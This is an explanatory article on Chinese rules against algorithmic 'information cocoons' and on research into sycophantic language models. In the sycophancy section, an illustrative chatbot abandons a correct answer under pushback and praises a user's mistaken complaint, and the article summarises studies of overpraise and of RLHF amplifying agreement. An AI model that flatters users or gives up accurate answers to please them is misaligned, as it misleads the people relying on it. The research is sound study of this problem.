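# Chinese rules against information cocoons and the regulation of sycophantic language models

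## What are information cocoons and sycophantic language models?

An information cocoon is an information environment in which people encounter only what they choose and what pleases them. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term in 2006. Chinese regulators now use it mostly for feeds that an algorithm narrows to what a person already likes, and they require the platforms that run such feeds to prevent this narrowing.

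Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. The closest phrase to this in Chinese law is in the Anthropomorphic AI Measures, interim rules on AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction. Since 15 July 2026 they have forbidden those services to "excessively cater" to users (过度迎合用户). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued both these measures and the rules against information cocoons, which raises the question of whether its approach to feeds could also work for chatbots, in China or elsewhere.

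### Cocoons, echo chambers and filter bubbles

Sunstein started from a forecast by Nicholas Negroponte, a technologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that readers would have a "Daily Me", a newspaper containing only the subjects and viewpoints each reader had picked. In *Infotopia* (2006), Sunstein called the risk in this an information cocoon, a world of communication in which we hear only what we select and what soothes and pleases us. He wrote that cocoons are comfortable because everyone inside them agrees, but that they lead to serious errors. A company in a cocoon will rarely prosper, since nobody properly challenges its decisions, and political leaders in a cocoon think badly because their prejudices harden.

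In this definition, people build the cocoon themselves through their own choices, and algorithms play no part. Sunstein also worried at least as much about institutions as about readers. The media researcher Ethan Zuckerman, who had commented on parts of the manuscript, observed in *Cass Sunstein's Infotopia* (2006) that the book's cases are governments and firms avoiding uncomfortable truths, not individuals surrounded by sympathetic media. Sunstein also wrote that many internet users are curious and look for views unlike their own, and he had high hopes for wikis and prediction markets as ways to pool scattered knowledge.

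An echo chamber is a group whose members connect with people who share their views, and those views grow stronger as they circulate. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, Sunstein attributes this to the arguments people hear. Opponents of nuclear power who talk mostly to each other will hear many arguments against it and few in favour, so anyone who listens carefully will end up more opposed. Sunstein and two colleagues tested the idea in Colorado by asking groups of five to seven citizens, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberal groups became more liberal, the conservative groups became more conservative, and opinions within each group drew closer together. Zuckerman reasonably cautions that the researchers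 chose fairly uniform groups and gave them no opposing material, and that experiments that mixed people and briefed them on both sides produced very different results.

In a filter bubble, an algorithm shows a person some things and hides the rest. The internet activist Eli Pariser popularized the term in 2011 with an anecdote about asking two friends with similar backgrounds to search for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One saw investment information and the other saw news. In *Filter bubble*, a critical review of the idea, Bruns (2019) objects that Pariser never clearly defined the term and that Sunstein never properly defined the echo chamber. As a result, he argues, researchers have had to supply their own definitions, and their results are hard to compare. Bruns's own definitions differ from the common ones. He defines an echo chamber as a group of people who preferentially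 *connect* with each other, and a filter bubble as a group who preferentially *communicate* with each other. Neither definition requires an algorithm.

"Information cocoon" is the broadest of these terms. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, an article on compulsive video watching, treats the filter bubble as something a platform's technology does, the echo chamber as a structure of social ties, and the cocoon as the user's resulting condition, whether it came from either of these or from the user's own selection. This distinction is useful, although Sunstein has not always kept the terms apart. In an interview with Harvard Law School, he spoke of people sorting themselves into "echo chambers or information cocoons".

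Chinese researchers write about information cocoons far more than researchers elsewhere do. Liu, Wan and Yu (2024), in *信息与茧房* ("Information and cocoons"), searched two large academic databases in November 2020 and found 532 articles on the subject in the Chinese one and two in the international one. Echo chambers showed the opposite pattern, with 118 international papers in communication studies and 23 Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues found three competing definitions among the Chinese authors. Some hold that recommendation algorithms cause the cocoon by showing people more of the same content. Others, closer to Sunstein, attribute it to people's habit of choosing what agrees with them, and two of these argue that a cocoon can form without any algorithm. A third group uses the term for the result, a narrowing of information and a hardening of views, without specifying the cause. A regulator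 who makes platforms responsible for cocoons leans towards the first definition, since a platform can change its algorithm much more easily than its users' tastes.

### How a recommendation algorithm works

A recommendation algorithm selects and ranks items that already exist, such as videos, articles or products. Chinese companies now publish outlines of theirs. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, put the principles of its algorithm online on 30 March 2025, as TechNode reported in *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025), and later added an animated demonstration, which Huanqiu described in *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序*. The shopping app Diantao (点淘) has a shorter account for its users. Put together, they describe roughly this procedure:

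1. The platform records what a person does: what they search for, open and watch.
2. From these records, a model predicts what the person, or a group of similar people, will like. Douyin's version turns each user into one list of numbers and each video into another, and treats a close match between the lists as a sign of interest.
3. The system retrieves a manageable set of candidates from an enormous stock (Douyin's users upload on the order of a hundred million items a day), and a further model scores and ranks them.
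4. The person watches some of the results and skips others. These reactions go back into the records, and the predictions change.

Step 3 can narrow a feed even when every prediction is correct. Suppose a woman finishes 60% of the cooking videos she starts and 55% of the news videos. She likes both about equally, but a system that ranks purely by the chance of finishing will put cooking in all of the first ten places. Step 4 reinforces this because she can only react to what she sees. The new records are all about cooking, so the estimate for news relies on older and sparser data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same loop in general terms, with exposure shaping behaviour, behaviour becoming training data, and the data shaping the next round of exposure.

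The usual remedy is to rank items by more than predicted interest. Diantao spreads out items of the same type, and Douyin adds random variation. Visitors to the demonstration can increase that variation with a slider and watch the list change. Some variety also helps the platform, because showing a person different things provides more information about their tastes when the system's predictions are uncertain.

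The strength of the loop depends on the recommendation model. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) ran several recommendation models on simulated online shoppers. Only one, a neural network, kept the overall variety of purchases near its original level. Some models made shoppers' purchases much more alike, while others made them slightly less alike. These results come from simulated shopping, and it is disputed whether real feeds narrow what people see.

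### What counts as sycophancy

A language model writes its answers instead of selecting them from existing content, so it can please the user with any sentence. For example, a man asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. He replies that he is fairly sure it is Sydney, because he used to live there. The chatbot apologises, thanks him for the correction and agrees that the capital is Sydney. He adds that he is going to complain about his daughter's teacher, who marked "Sydney" wrong in a test, and the chatbot praises him for standing up for his child.

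The easiest form of sycophancy to test is giving up a correct answer under pushback, as happens in the middle of this exchange. A researcher asks a factual question, objects to the right answer without offering evidence, and checks whether the model changes its answer.

A model may also echo a user's opinion before the user has objected to anything. To test for this, researchers ask the same question twice, changing only the view that the user claims to hold. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes with that view. According to *PARROT* (2025), a paper on a newer test of this kind, Sharma and colleagues found both behaviours in several major assistants, as well as biased feedback and the copying of users' mistakes, in 2023 work that shaped much of the later research.

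Sycophantic praise is harder to define, because praise can also be kind and deserved. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimate how much praise an answer contains and how much the situation warrants, and count only the excess as sycophantic. The warranted amount rises with the quality of the user's work and falls with the ability expected of that user. Warm congratulations on a simple sum suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. One of their test users, a teacher, offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the tension in it "genuinely interesting". That model overpraised in 41.9% of its responses to moral reasoning and 0.3% of its responses on chemistry, so a test that used only questions with a right answer would have missed nearly all of the overpraise. The line between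 warranted and excessive praise is uncertain, though. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled responses independently agreed only moderately with the researchers.

The last form is endorsing bad conduct, as when the chatbot encourages the complaint against the teacher. Cheng and colleagues (2025) put more than 10,000 queries to 11 models, in a study that *PARROT* also summarises. The models affirmed people who asked for advice far more often than human advisers did, and they often endorsed moral claims that contradicted each other.

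Researchers disagree about what these forms have in common. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) documents the confusion, including one pair of researchers who replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to draw a boundary. They call a response sycophantic if the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference, a self-image), the response moves towards that cue, and the movement makes the response less sound, for example because it drops a needed correction. The apology about Sydney meets all three conditions. If the man had given good evidence that the first answer was wrong, changing it would have been justified, and sympathy for a parent's annoyance would have been ordinary tact. The test does not require a factual error, so it also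 covers flattery and one-sided advice. It is broader than the definitions behind most measurements, but it also depends more on judgment, and Li and colleagues have so far tried it on only 48 examples.

### How preference training can reward agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it so that people like its answers. This second stage, preference training, usually goes as follows. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person marks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that reproduces the choices. In the standard formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

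P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that answers with high scores become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

where β stands for how hard the developers push.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that raters' comparisons can introduce flattery even though nobody asks for it. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the most common kind of preference training. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%, and raters who compare the two kinds of answer pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. The formula turns this mild preference into a score gap of about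 0.4. If β, the training pressure, is 1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 27%. If β is 5, the share rises to about 65%, even though the raters' preference is the same.

The derivation also implies that moderate pressure has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with the false belief at the outset. It further implies that the strength of each preference matters, not just which answer wins most comparisons. For example, if raters compared one agreeing answer with ten corrections, they might prefer it to nine of them by 60 to 40 but prefer the tenth correction, an excellent one, by 99 to 1. The scores would then favour correcting the user on average, even though agreement won nine of the ten comparisons.

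Shapira and colleagues also tested how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Preference training therefore does not always produce sycophancy, and on most of these questions it favoured correcting the user. The commercial reward models behind the large chatbots are not public, and their figures could be higher or lower.

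It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. They may find a supportive answer more pleasant, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second cause is strongest when the same person writes the question and judges the answers, but they have not tested this.

### The CAC and the kinds of Chinese rule

The CAC supervises online content in China and shares responsibility for data protection and network security with other authorities. It writes rules, keeps the register in which companies must file certain algorithms, summons companies for talks, orders them to make changes and fines them. It is both a state body and the office of a Communist Party commission on internet policy, so it carries out Party decisions as well as statutes. Local branches do much of the daily work.

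Four kinds of document matter for information cocoons and chatbots, and they differ in how far they bind a company. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee passes statutes (法律), such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Statutes bind everyone, and the courts apply them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank just below statutes.

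Most of the rules on algorithms and AI are departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries and bodies such as the CAC issue within their own fields. Companies must obey them, but a departmental rule has to stay within the statutes and regulations above it, and by itself it can create only light penalties: warnings, public criticism and limited fines. One example is the Recommendation Provisions, the rules on recommendation algorithms in force since 1 March 2022. According to the official text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), they are based on three statutes and one administrative regulation, and any statute or regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence. The draft had put the CAC alone in charge. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) point out in their English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, that other authorities joined it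 in the final version; the ministries for industry and for public security and the market regulator all signed. The Anthropomorphic AI Measures and the Generative AI Measures of 2023, which cover AI services open to the public, are also departmental rules. Both are binding, but their titles include the word "interim", which signals that the authorities expect to revise them.

In a campaign notice, the authorities announce that they will concentrate on certain problems for some months, and they list what local offices should inspect and what platforms should fix. One such notice began the drive against information cocoons and other algorithm problems that ran from November 2024 to February 2025. A notice is not law, so the CAC can punish a company only for breaking a statute or a rule. Platforms still have good reason to comply, since the office that issues the notice also conducts the inspections.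 Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down on Info Bubbles*, reported that several large platforms were reworking their feeds in response to the regulator's pressure.

Technical standards explain how to meet a duty, such as which tests to run on a system and what results are good enough. China has mandatory national standards, which companies must follow, and recommended ones, which they may ignore unless a law, rule or contract refers to them. Even a recommended standard can matter in practice, because an official deciding whether a company's safeguards are adequate may have no other standard to judge them by.

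## How did the information cocoon enter Chinese regulation, and what must platforms do about it?

Chinese scholars took up Sunstein's metaphor around 2011, and the Communist Party's main newspaper used it to criticize news apps in 2017. In November 2024, the CAC and three other authorities used the term when they told platforms to prevent information cocoons. The binding rules were issued between 2017 and 2024 and do not use the term. The Recommendation Provisions of 2022 impose duties concerning addiction, user profiles, front pages and options to turn recommendations off, all of which can affect how narrow a feed becomes. The article most relevant to cocoons encourages platforms to break up runs of similar content, but compliance is voluntary and the Provisions set no penalty for ignoring it.

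### How the cocoon became a complaint about algorithms

The Chinese term, 信息茧房, refers to a silkworm's cocoon. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a 2022 Chinese commentary translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the information people choose to silk that gradually wraps them up. The image fits Sunstein's idea well because a silkworm spins its own cocoon. Many Chinese scholars, however, came to believe that algorithms create the cocoon.

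Liu and colleagues also traced how Chinese research on information cocoons changed over time. The first papers, in 2011 and 2012, introduced the term and discussed information technology in general, with little argument. Between 2013 and 2015, scholars mostly studied social media such as the microblogging site Weibo. In 2016 they turned to Toutiao, a news app from Douyin's owner, ByteDance, and from 2017 new keywords included "algorithmic recommendation" and "artificial intelligence". Five of the twenty most influential keywords in the Chinese literature referred directly to algorithms. The international papers on echo chambers dealt with Facebook and Twitter, and with readers who avoid opinions they dislike.

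Part of the difference comes from where people got their news. About half of American adults got some of their news from Facebook in 2019, and much of what they saw there came through friends. Chinese readers relied mainly on news apps, where a company's software chose the articles, so Chinese scholars who wanted to explain why people read a narrow range of news considered algorithms from the start.

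If algorithms cause information cocoons, better algorithms should reduce them, and several of the papers that Liu and colleagues review propose improvements. Peng Lan wrote in 2018 that algorithms should sometimes offer people things outside their habits. In 2019 Wang Ke proposed, among other remedies, better-weighted recommendations, human gatekeepers, control over the direction of content and ways of holding platforms responsible. Versions of these ideas later appeared in the rules. Yan Qihong argued in 2020 that a system that recommends from a person's reading history is more likely to produce a cocoon than one that relies on similar users, location or searches, but the rules treat all these kinds of personalised feed alike.

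The idea also spread faster than the evidence for it. Liu Qiang and Zhao Xi reviewed more than 300 foreign papers on echo chambers for *算法中选择的同化与异化* ("Assimilation and alienation of choice in algorithms"). They found that researchers abroad increasingly considered the fear of filter bubbles exaggerated, and that Chinese empirical work lagged behind.

### From newspaper attacks to official policy

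On 6 July 2017 *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, published a commentary by Lu Hong titled "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms". China Media Project (2017), a research group that follows Chinese journalism, translated it in full. Lu complained that once a reader opened a single article, an app would flood the screen with related ones that the reader had no way to refuse. Lu granted that algorithms save readers time and make writers think about their audience, but said that some apps had become blander and some once impartial publishers had become biased. Many readers took the piece as an attack on Toutiao. The word "cocoon" does not appear in the translation.

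The term "information cocoons" appeared in September, when the newspaper's website began a series on recommendation algorithms. The China Story's *Arguing with Robots* gives the title of the first part, from 18 September, as "We cannot allow algorithms to decide content". This time the criticism named Toutiao, an app that claimed 175 million monthly users, who spent an average of 76 minutes a day on it. Its slogan promised that only the news you care about makes the headlines. TechNode (2017) summarises the objection as being that people who read only what they like never meet other viewpoints or unfamiliar kinds of news. According to Denton (2017), in *Another round of internet censorship*, the newspaper warned that users of such feeds could end up in "information cocoons". The first part of the series proposed a good human editor as the remedy, according to The China Story.

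Regulators acted against Toutiao the following April over vulgar content. China Daily's *Aggregators must give up vulgar news* (2018) reports that the broadcasting regulator ordered the company to close one of its smaller apps, that Toutiao itself left the app stores for three weeks, and that its chief executive, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public. Officials can identify a vulgar video much more easily than a narrow feed, because each item in the feed may be harmless.

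The CAC's December 2019 rules on the "ecology" of online content mainly regulated the content itself, sorting it into kinds that platforms should promote, kinds they should guard against and kinds that are illegal. They also required platforms with personalised recommendations to provide for manual intervention and user choice. The Recommendation Provisions include both requirements and still refer platforms to the ecology rules for handling harmful content.

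In September 2021 nine authorities, including the CAC and the Party's Central Propaganda Department, set out a three-year plan for governing algorithms. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, provides the text in Chinese and English as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). The authorities asked for a filing system, specialist teams to assess algorithms, and disclosure of what each algorithm optimises for. They did not mention cocoons, but they wrote that the misuse of algorithms threatens "ideological security", social fairness and users' rights, and all the later rules combine these concerns.

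### Why a narrow feed worries Chinese officials and writers

Some objections concern users' welfare. Sixth Tone's *It's Time to Pop China's Online Filter Bubbles* (2021), an opinion piece in a Shanghai online magazine, describes a man who flew into the city with two phones, one of which had not yet updated its location. The phones showed him completely different news, both national and local. The writer blames such filtering for isolation and prejudice. The writer also accuses companies of getting people hooked and then using what they know about them to charge some customers more, and argues for outside oversight because the companies have not corrected themselves. On this view, users need a way to see what the platform has inferred about them and to change it or switch it off.

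Addiction is a separate problem from narrow feeds, although officials usually mention the two together. A person can spend six hours a day on a feed that mixes football, history, comedy and news. Variety may even keep people watching longer, because twenty cooking videos in a row become dull. A rule requiring more varied feeds could therefore make them more addictive, and limits on viewing time could leave a narrow feed just as narrow.

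The Party also wants its messages to reach everyone. David Bandurski, the director of China Media Project, asked whether this was behind the July commentary, since the Party tries to maintain stability by guiding public opinion and readers of a personalised app can filter its guidance out. One commentary is thin evidence for a motive, but some Chinese academics have made the same argument openly. In a 2019 study of cocoons and ideological authority, *基于“信息茧房”理论的意识形态话语权研究*, Gong Lihong, a scholar at a school of Marxism, wrote that personalised feeds dissolve and isolate mainstream ideology, and urged those who supervise ideology to keep firm control of public discourse. Jiang Junming, the deputy head of another such school, listed cocoons among the obstacles to spreading mainstream ideology in *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略* (2024). Neither writer speaks for the CAC, but their papers show that the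 cocoon was a political concern in China as well as a source of boredom or loneliness for users.

This motive does not require less personalisation. Jiang also values recommendation algorithms as a way to match messages to audiences. The nine authorities wanted companies to be more accurate and effective in spreading "positive energy", the official phrase for uplifting content that supports the Party line. A feed that chose the right patriotic video for each viewer would satisfy them, even if it were as personalised as any other.

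The reasons for regulating information cocoons can conflict. A woman who wants only cooking videos and watches them for twenty minutes a day is not addicted, and she would probably resent help with a choice she made herself. The main reason to change her feed is that she misses something others think she should see, either opposing opinions, as Sunstein would argue, or official news. No published Chinese document specifies which reason takes precedence in such a case.

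### What the Recommendation Provisions require

The Provisions bind any company that uses recommendation algorithms to provide online information in mainland China. Seven articles matter most for cocoons.

Under Article 8, platforms must regularly review their algorithms, the data behind them and the results they produce, and may not set up models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The article does not define addiction or limit viewing time. It also does not forbid platforms from ranking videos by how long people are likely to watch, which is the most obvious suspected cause of addiction.

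Article 10 covers interest tags, the labels such as "cooking" or "football" that a system adds to a user's profile. Platforms need rules for what goes into a profile, and they may not record keywords from illegal or harmful content as interests. If a man watches a video promoting illegal gambling, for example, the platform must not add "gambling" to his tags and send him more. A profile with a single lawful tag complies with the article. The draft had also banned discriminatory and biased tags, but the authorities removed that ban from the final version, as Toner and colleagues point out.

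Article 11 requires platforms to provide for manual intervention and user choice, and to actively show content that fits "mainstream values" in the most visible places: the front page, trending searches, ranked lists, selected topics and pop-up windows. These are largely places many users share. The article therefore does little to vary the personalised part of a feed, but it puts the same approved material in front of people whatever their tastes, and of the seven it serves the Party's motive most directly.

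Article 12 comes closest to addressing information cocoons. To avoid harmful effects on users, it encourages platforms to use techniques such as removing repeated content (内容去重) and scattering similar items (打散干预), and to make their rules for searching, ranking and recommending more transparent. Toner and colleagues translate 内容去重 as "content de-weighting". 重 can mean either "weight" or "repeat", but here it means "repeat", so "de-duplication" is the better translation.

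De-duplication removes repeat copies of a clip the user has already received. Scattering reorders what remains. Suppose the ten highest-scoring videos for the woman who likes cooking are all about cooking, and the platform allows only one video of each type in any three in a row. Cooking videos can then fill the first, fourth, seventh and tenth places, and other subjects take the remaining six.

The rule works only if the system has retrieved enough videos on other subjects to fill the gaps. It also depends on how the platform defines a type. If types are subjects, ten videos on housing, schools, trade and other topics count as varied even if every speaker holds the same opinion. Scattering videos by subject would not address Sunstein's worry that people stop hearing disagreement.

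Articles 16 and 17 give users information and control. Under Article 16, a platform must tell people clearly that it uses recommendation algorithms, and publish their basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. The shopping app Diantao's page shows how uninformative these disclosures can be. It describes the data the app uses and explains how to hide a broadcaster or a type of livestream, but it gives the algorithm's purpose only as showing users livestreams or videos. The plan of September 2021 had asked for the algorithm's optimisation objective. If Diantao had to state that, users could learn whether the feed is optimised for sales, viewing time or something else.

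Article 17 requires platforms to offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the platform must stop providing them immediately. Platforms must also let users choose or delete the tags used to generate their recommendations. If an algorithm has a major influence on a person's rights or interests, the platform must provide an explanation and bear any liability the law provides.

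These controls have practical limits. An IT professional whose commentary CSIS translated went looking for the off switches in several major apps and still needed some time to find them. The commentary suggests requiring platforms to get express permission before they personalise anything, in the manner of European data protection law. Deleting tags suits a system that stores readable labels, but Douyin, as described earlier, turns each user into a list of numbers, which may have no "cooking" entry to delete. A person who switches personalisation off may simply get whatever is most popular, which ends the personal narrowing without making the feed broad.

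Article 24 requires services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities" to file with the authorities. These are services able to shape public opinion or move people to act. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must register its name, the type of algorithm and the field in which it uses it, and submit a self-assessment and the text it plans to publish. Under Article 25, the authorities must accept the filing within thirty working days if the documents are complete. A filing number is therefore not evidence that anyone has judged a feed varied enough. Separately, Article 28 allows the authorities to carry out their own assessments and set deadlines for corrections.

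### The missing word and the missing penalty

The word "cocoon" (茧房) does not appear in the official Chinese text of the Provisions, but people still read the idea into it. The CSIS commentary, published in the year the Provisions took effect, describes them as forbidding companies to create information cocoons. That may be what the authorities hoped for, but it overstates what the law requires.

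Article 12 "encourages" (鼓励) platforms to remove repeats and scatter similar content. The August 2021 draft used "shall" (应当) instead, as the Chinese and English versions in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) show. Under the draft, a platform that failed to take these steps would have broken the rule and could have been fined 5,000 to 30,000 yuan.

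The final version has two articles on liability. Article 31 sets its own penalties for breaches of Articles 8, 10, 16, 17 and 24, among others. Article 32 leaves breaches of a second group, which includes Article 11, to whatever other laws and rules provide. Article 12 is the only one of the seventeen articles on how platforms must handle information and treat their users (Articles 6 to 22) that is in neither list.

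Under the draft, a platform that did not let users turn off personalised recommendations faced only whatever penalties other laws and rules might contain. Under the final text, platforms can be fined for violating any part of Article 17, which includes this requirement. The authorities thus strengthened the user's right to leave a personalised feed but made it optional for platforms to vary that feed.

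The reason may have been practical, since an inspector can quickly check whether an off switch exists but would struggle to judge how much similar content is too much. Companies may also have objected to a binding duty during the month of public comment. Both explanations are guesses, and Toner and colleagues do not include the change in their summary of how the draft and final text differ.

Article 14 does not fill the gap, although it forbids platforms to "over-recommend" content and carries a fine. It lists this practice alongside fake accounts, rigged rankings and manipulated trending lists, and it concerns interference that influences public opinion or evades supervision. It does not cover an ordinary feed that shows a user too much content about cooking.

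Even where Article 31 applies, the authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for correction. They order the company to suspend updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,400 to 14,000 US dollars) only if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Such a fine is trivial for a large platform, but the suspension could cost far more because a news or video app quickly becomes less useful when it cannot add new content.

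If another statute or administrative regulation sets its own penalties, those also apply in place of Article 31's. This matters most for personal data, because the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. A company that builds profiles without consent could therefore face a large penalty for using data unlawfully, but a narrow feed built from properly collected data would not breach that law.

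### What the 2024 notice and checklist added

The CAC ran a campaign on algorithms soon after the Provisions took effect. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022) gives the announcement. A later campaign, in 2024–25, made cocoons a declared target. Its notice is dated 12 November 2024, and the CAC announced it on 24 November together with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator.

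The first problem listed in the notice was "information cocoons" created by repetitive recommendations. The others were manipulated trending lists, algorithms that put delivery riders and similar workers under harmful pressure, price discrimination against existing customers, and a lack of services that benefit users. The last of these included protection for children and the elderly. *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms* (Li, 2024) described the campaign as an effort both to prevent cocoons and to make companies promote "healthy content". According to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*, companies were to examine themselves by the end of December, the authorities would check the results in January, and an assessment would follow by 14 February 2025.

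The notice directed platforms to set up mechanisms to prevent information cocoons and, according to TechNode's summary, strictly prohibited pushing highly homogenised content that induces addiction. A notice cannot create a new offence, but the reference to addiction links repetitive content to Article 8 of the Provisions, which carries a fine, unlike Article 12. An inspector who wanted to punish a platform for a repetitive feed would probably need to argue that the repetition was addictive, because a feed that was merely narrow would still be hard to punish.

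The details are in a checklist that accompanied the campaign (算法专项治理清单指引). Cai Ming goes through it in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a compliance guide from the law firm Guantao. The table compares the checklist's items on feeds, as Cai describes them, with the Provisions and with *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), a voluntary standard on recommendation algorithms from the Internet Society of China, an industry association. Companies including Alibaba and Douyin's rival Kuaishou helped draft the standard.

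| | Recommendation Provisions (2022) | Campaign checklist (2024) | Industry standard (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar content | Encourages platforms to remove repeats and scatter similar items | Platforms should use the same techniques against cocoons and record the results | Must not use highly similar content to induce addiction; should scatter similar items |
| Interest tags | Users can choose or delete tags | Users can also see their tags, and can skip the screen that asks for interests | Must let users choose tags |
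| Off switch | Must work immediately | The app must also keep working normally, without frequent pop-ups asking the user to switch back | Must be convenient and effective |
| "Not interested" button | Not mentioned | Must exist, and must reduce similar content | Must exist |
| Control over the amount of each type | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Should exist |

Several checklist items close loopholes. Under the Provisions alone, a platform could offer an off switch and then ask users every morning to turn recommendations back on. It could make new users pick five interests before they saw any videos, which would start narrowing the feed on the first day. It could also offer a "not interested" button that only hid one video. The last item addresses a complaint Lu Hong made seven years earlier, that readers had no way to refuse.

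The ban on forced tags covers only part of the problem. Cai applies it to platforms that present users with a fixed list of interests. When a platform infers a person's interests from their behaviour, Cai instead applies data protection law, which requires the platform to have a clear purpose, collect only the data it needs and obtain consent. Most of the narrowing described earlier comes from such inferences. Users may well consent to this use of their data, and their feeds can still narrow just as much.

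Some of the new controls can even produce a narrower feed. Each time the woman who likes cooking presses "not interested" on a news video, the platform has to show her less news. After a few weeks her own choices may have built a cocoon in Sunstein's sense, even though the platform has followed the checklist. The checklist has no rule for a conflict between her wishes and the goal of variety. The industry standard does, because it recommends a varied feed only where the user has not clearly asked for certain types of content alone. That is easy to defend as respect for the user, but it would not satisfy someone who worries about the official news she never sees. The standard also recommends letting users adjust the strength of each type of content, which they could use to narrow their feeds further.

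The duty to record results may prove the most useful addition. According to Cai, platforms must have measures against cocoons and repetitive recommendations, summarize how well those measures work, and cooperate with official inspections. Cai advises companies to describe the measures in their public explanations and filed self-assessments, with flow charts or simplified code if necessary, and to keep the underlying documents and data. In Cai's reading, a company can no longer excuse itself by saying that nobody understands its algorithm. The advice on documents goes further than the checklist items Cai reports, but a careful company would probably follow it because it would have little else to show an inspector.

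An inspector would still need some way to judge the records. A single illegal item is enough to show that a platform's checks have failed, as the CSIS writer points out, but the effects of a recommendation algorithm show up only in statistics covering many users over a long time. To judge those effects, the inspector needs a measure of variety and a level below which a feed counts as a cocoon. The checklist, as Cai reports it, contains neither. The closest thing to an official definition comes from the state broadcaster's *算法推荐带来“信息茧房”* (2025), a news report that explains the cocoon as long exposure to similar information that narrows a person's view and fixes their opinions. A platform's records of clicks and viewing time can show the exposure but not the fixed opinions.

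The industry standard suggests three measures for recommendation systems: how much of the available content they cover, how well they match users' interests, and how satisfied users are. The last two rise when a platform gives people what they already like. Coverage usually describes the system as a whole, so it can be high even when each user sees little variety. If a platform has a hundred subjects and a hundred users who each see only one subject, coverage could still be 100%. A measure of the variety within each person's feed would expose the problem, but the standard does not list one.

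## What has enforcement changed?

Since 2022 the CAC has run several campaigns on recommendation algorithms, and the large platforms have responded with new controls and public explanations of how their feeds work. There appears to be no published evidence that the feeds became more varied. In May 2025 the CAC admitted that the new features had little noticeable effect and that the quality of recommended content was still too low. The enforcement it has publicised since then mostly concerns celebrity gossip in trending lists, unfair prices and the treatment of delivery riders.

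### The 2022 campaign and the quiet year after it

The first campaign began on 8 April 2022, five weeks after the Recommendation Provisions took effect, and ran until early December. In the notice, which DigiChina translated, the CAC told companies to register their algorithms, check them against the Provisions, and appoint staff responsible for algorithm security. Joint inspection teams would visit some companies, and local offices could inspect others. Companies whose measures fell short would get a deadline for corrections, and those that had broken the law would also face punishment. The CAC wanted platforms to spread more "positive energy", but it did not mention cocoons or ask anyone to measure how varied a feed was.

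Few of the investigations in the CAC's enforcement figures for 2022 ended in a fine. According to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities continue standardizing online law enforcement* (2023), the authorities investigated 8,608 websites and platforms that year. They warned 6,767 of them, stopped 621 from operating or updating, and fined 512, or about 6%. For the first half of the year, the South China Morning Post's *China's cyberspace watchdog reports 'significant results' in online platform regulation* (2022) gives 283 fines among more than 3,400 platforms that the CAC had summoned for talks. These figures cover every kind of online offence, so they do not show how many cases involved recommendations.

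Recommendation algorithms then became a lower priority. Liu Xin (2023), in *Legal Daily*, lists nine priorities for the 2023 campaigns, including rumours spread by independent accounts, paid trolls, harmful short videos and children's internet use in the summer holidays, but none mentioned recommendation algorithms. Officials reported the 2022 campaigns' results mainly as removals, including more than 54 million items of illegal or harmful information, and said they had dealt with 6.8 million accounts.

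### What platforms did in the 2024–25 campaign

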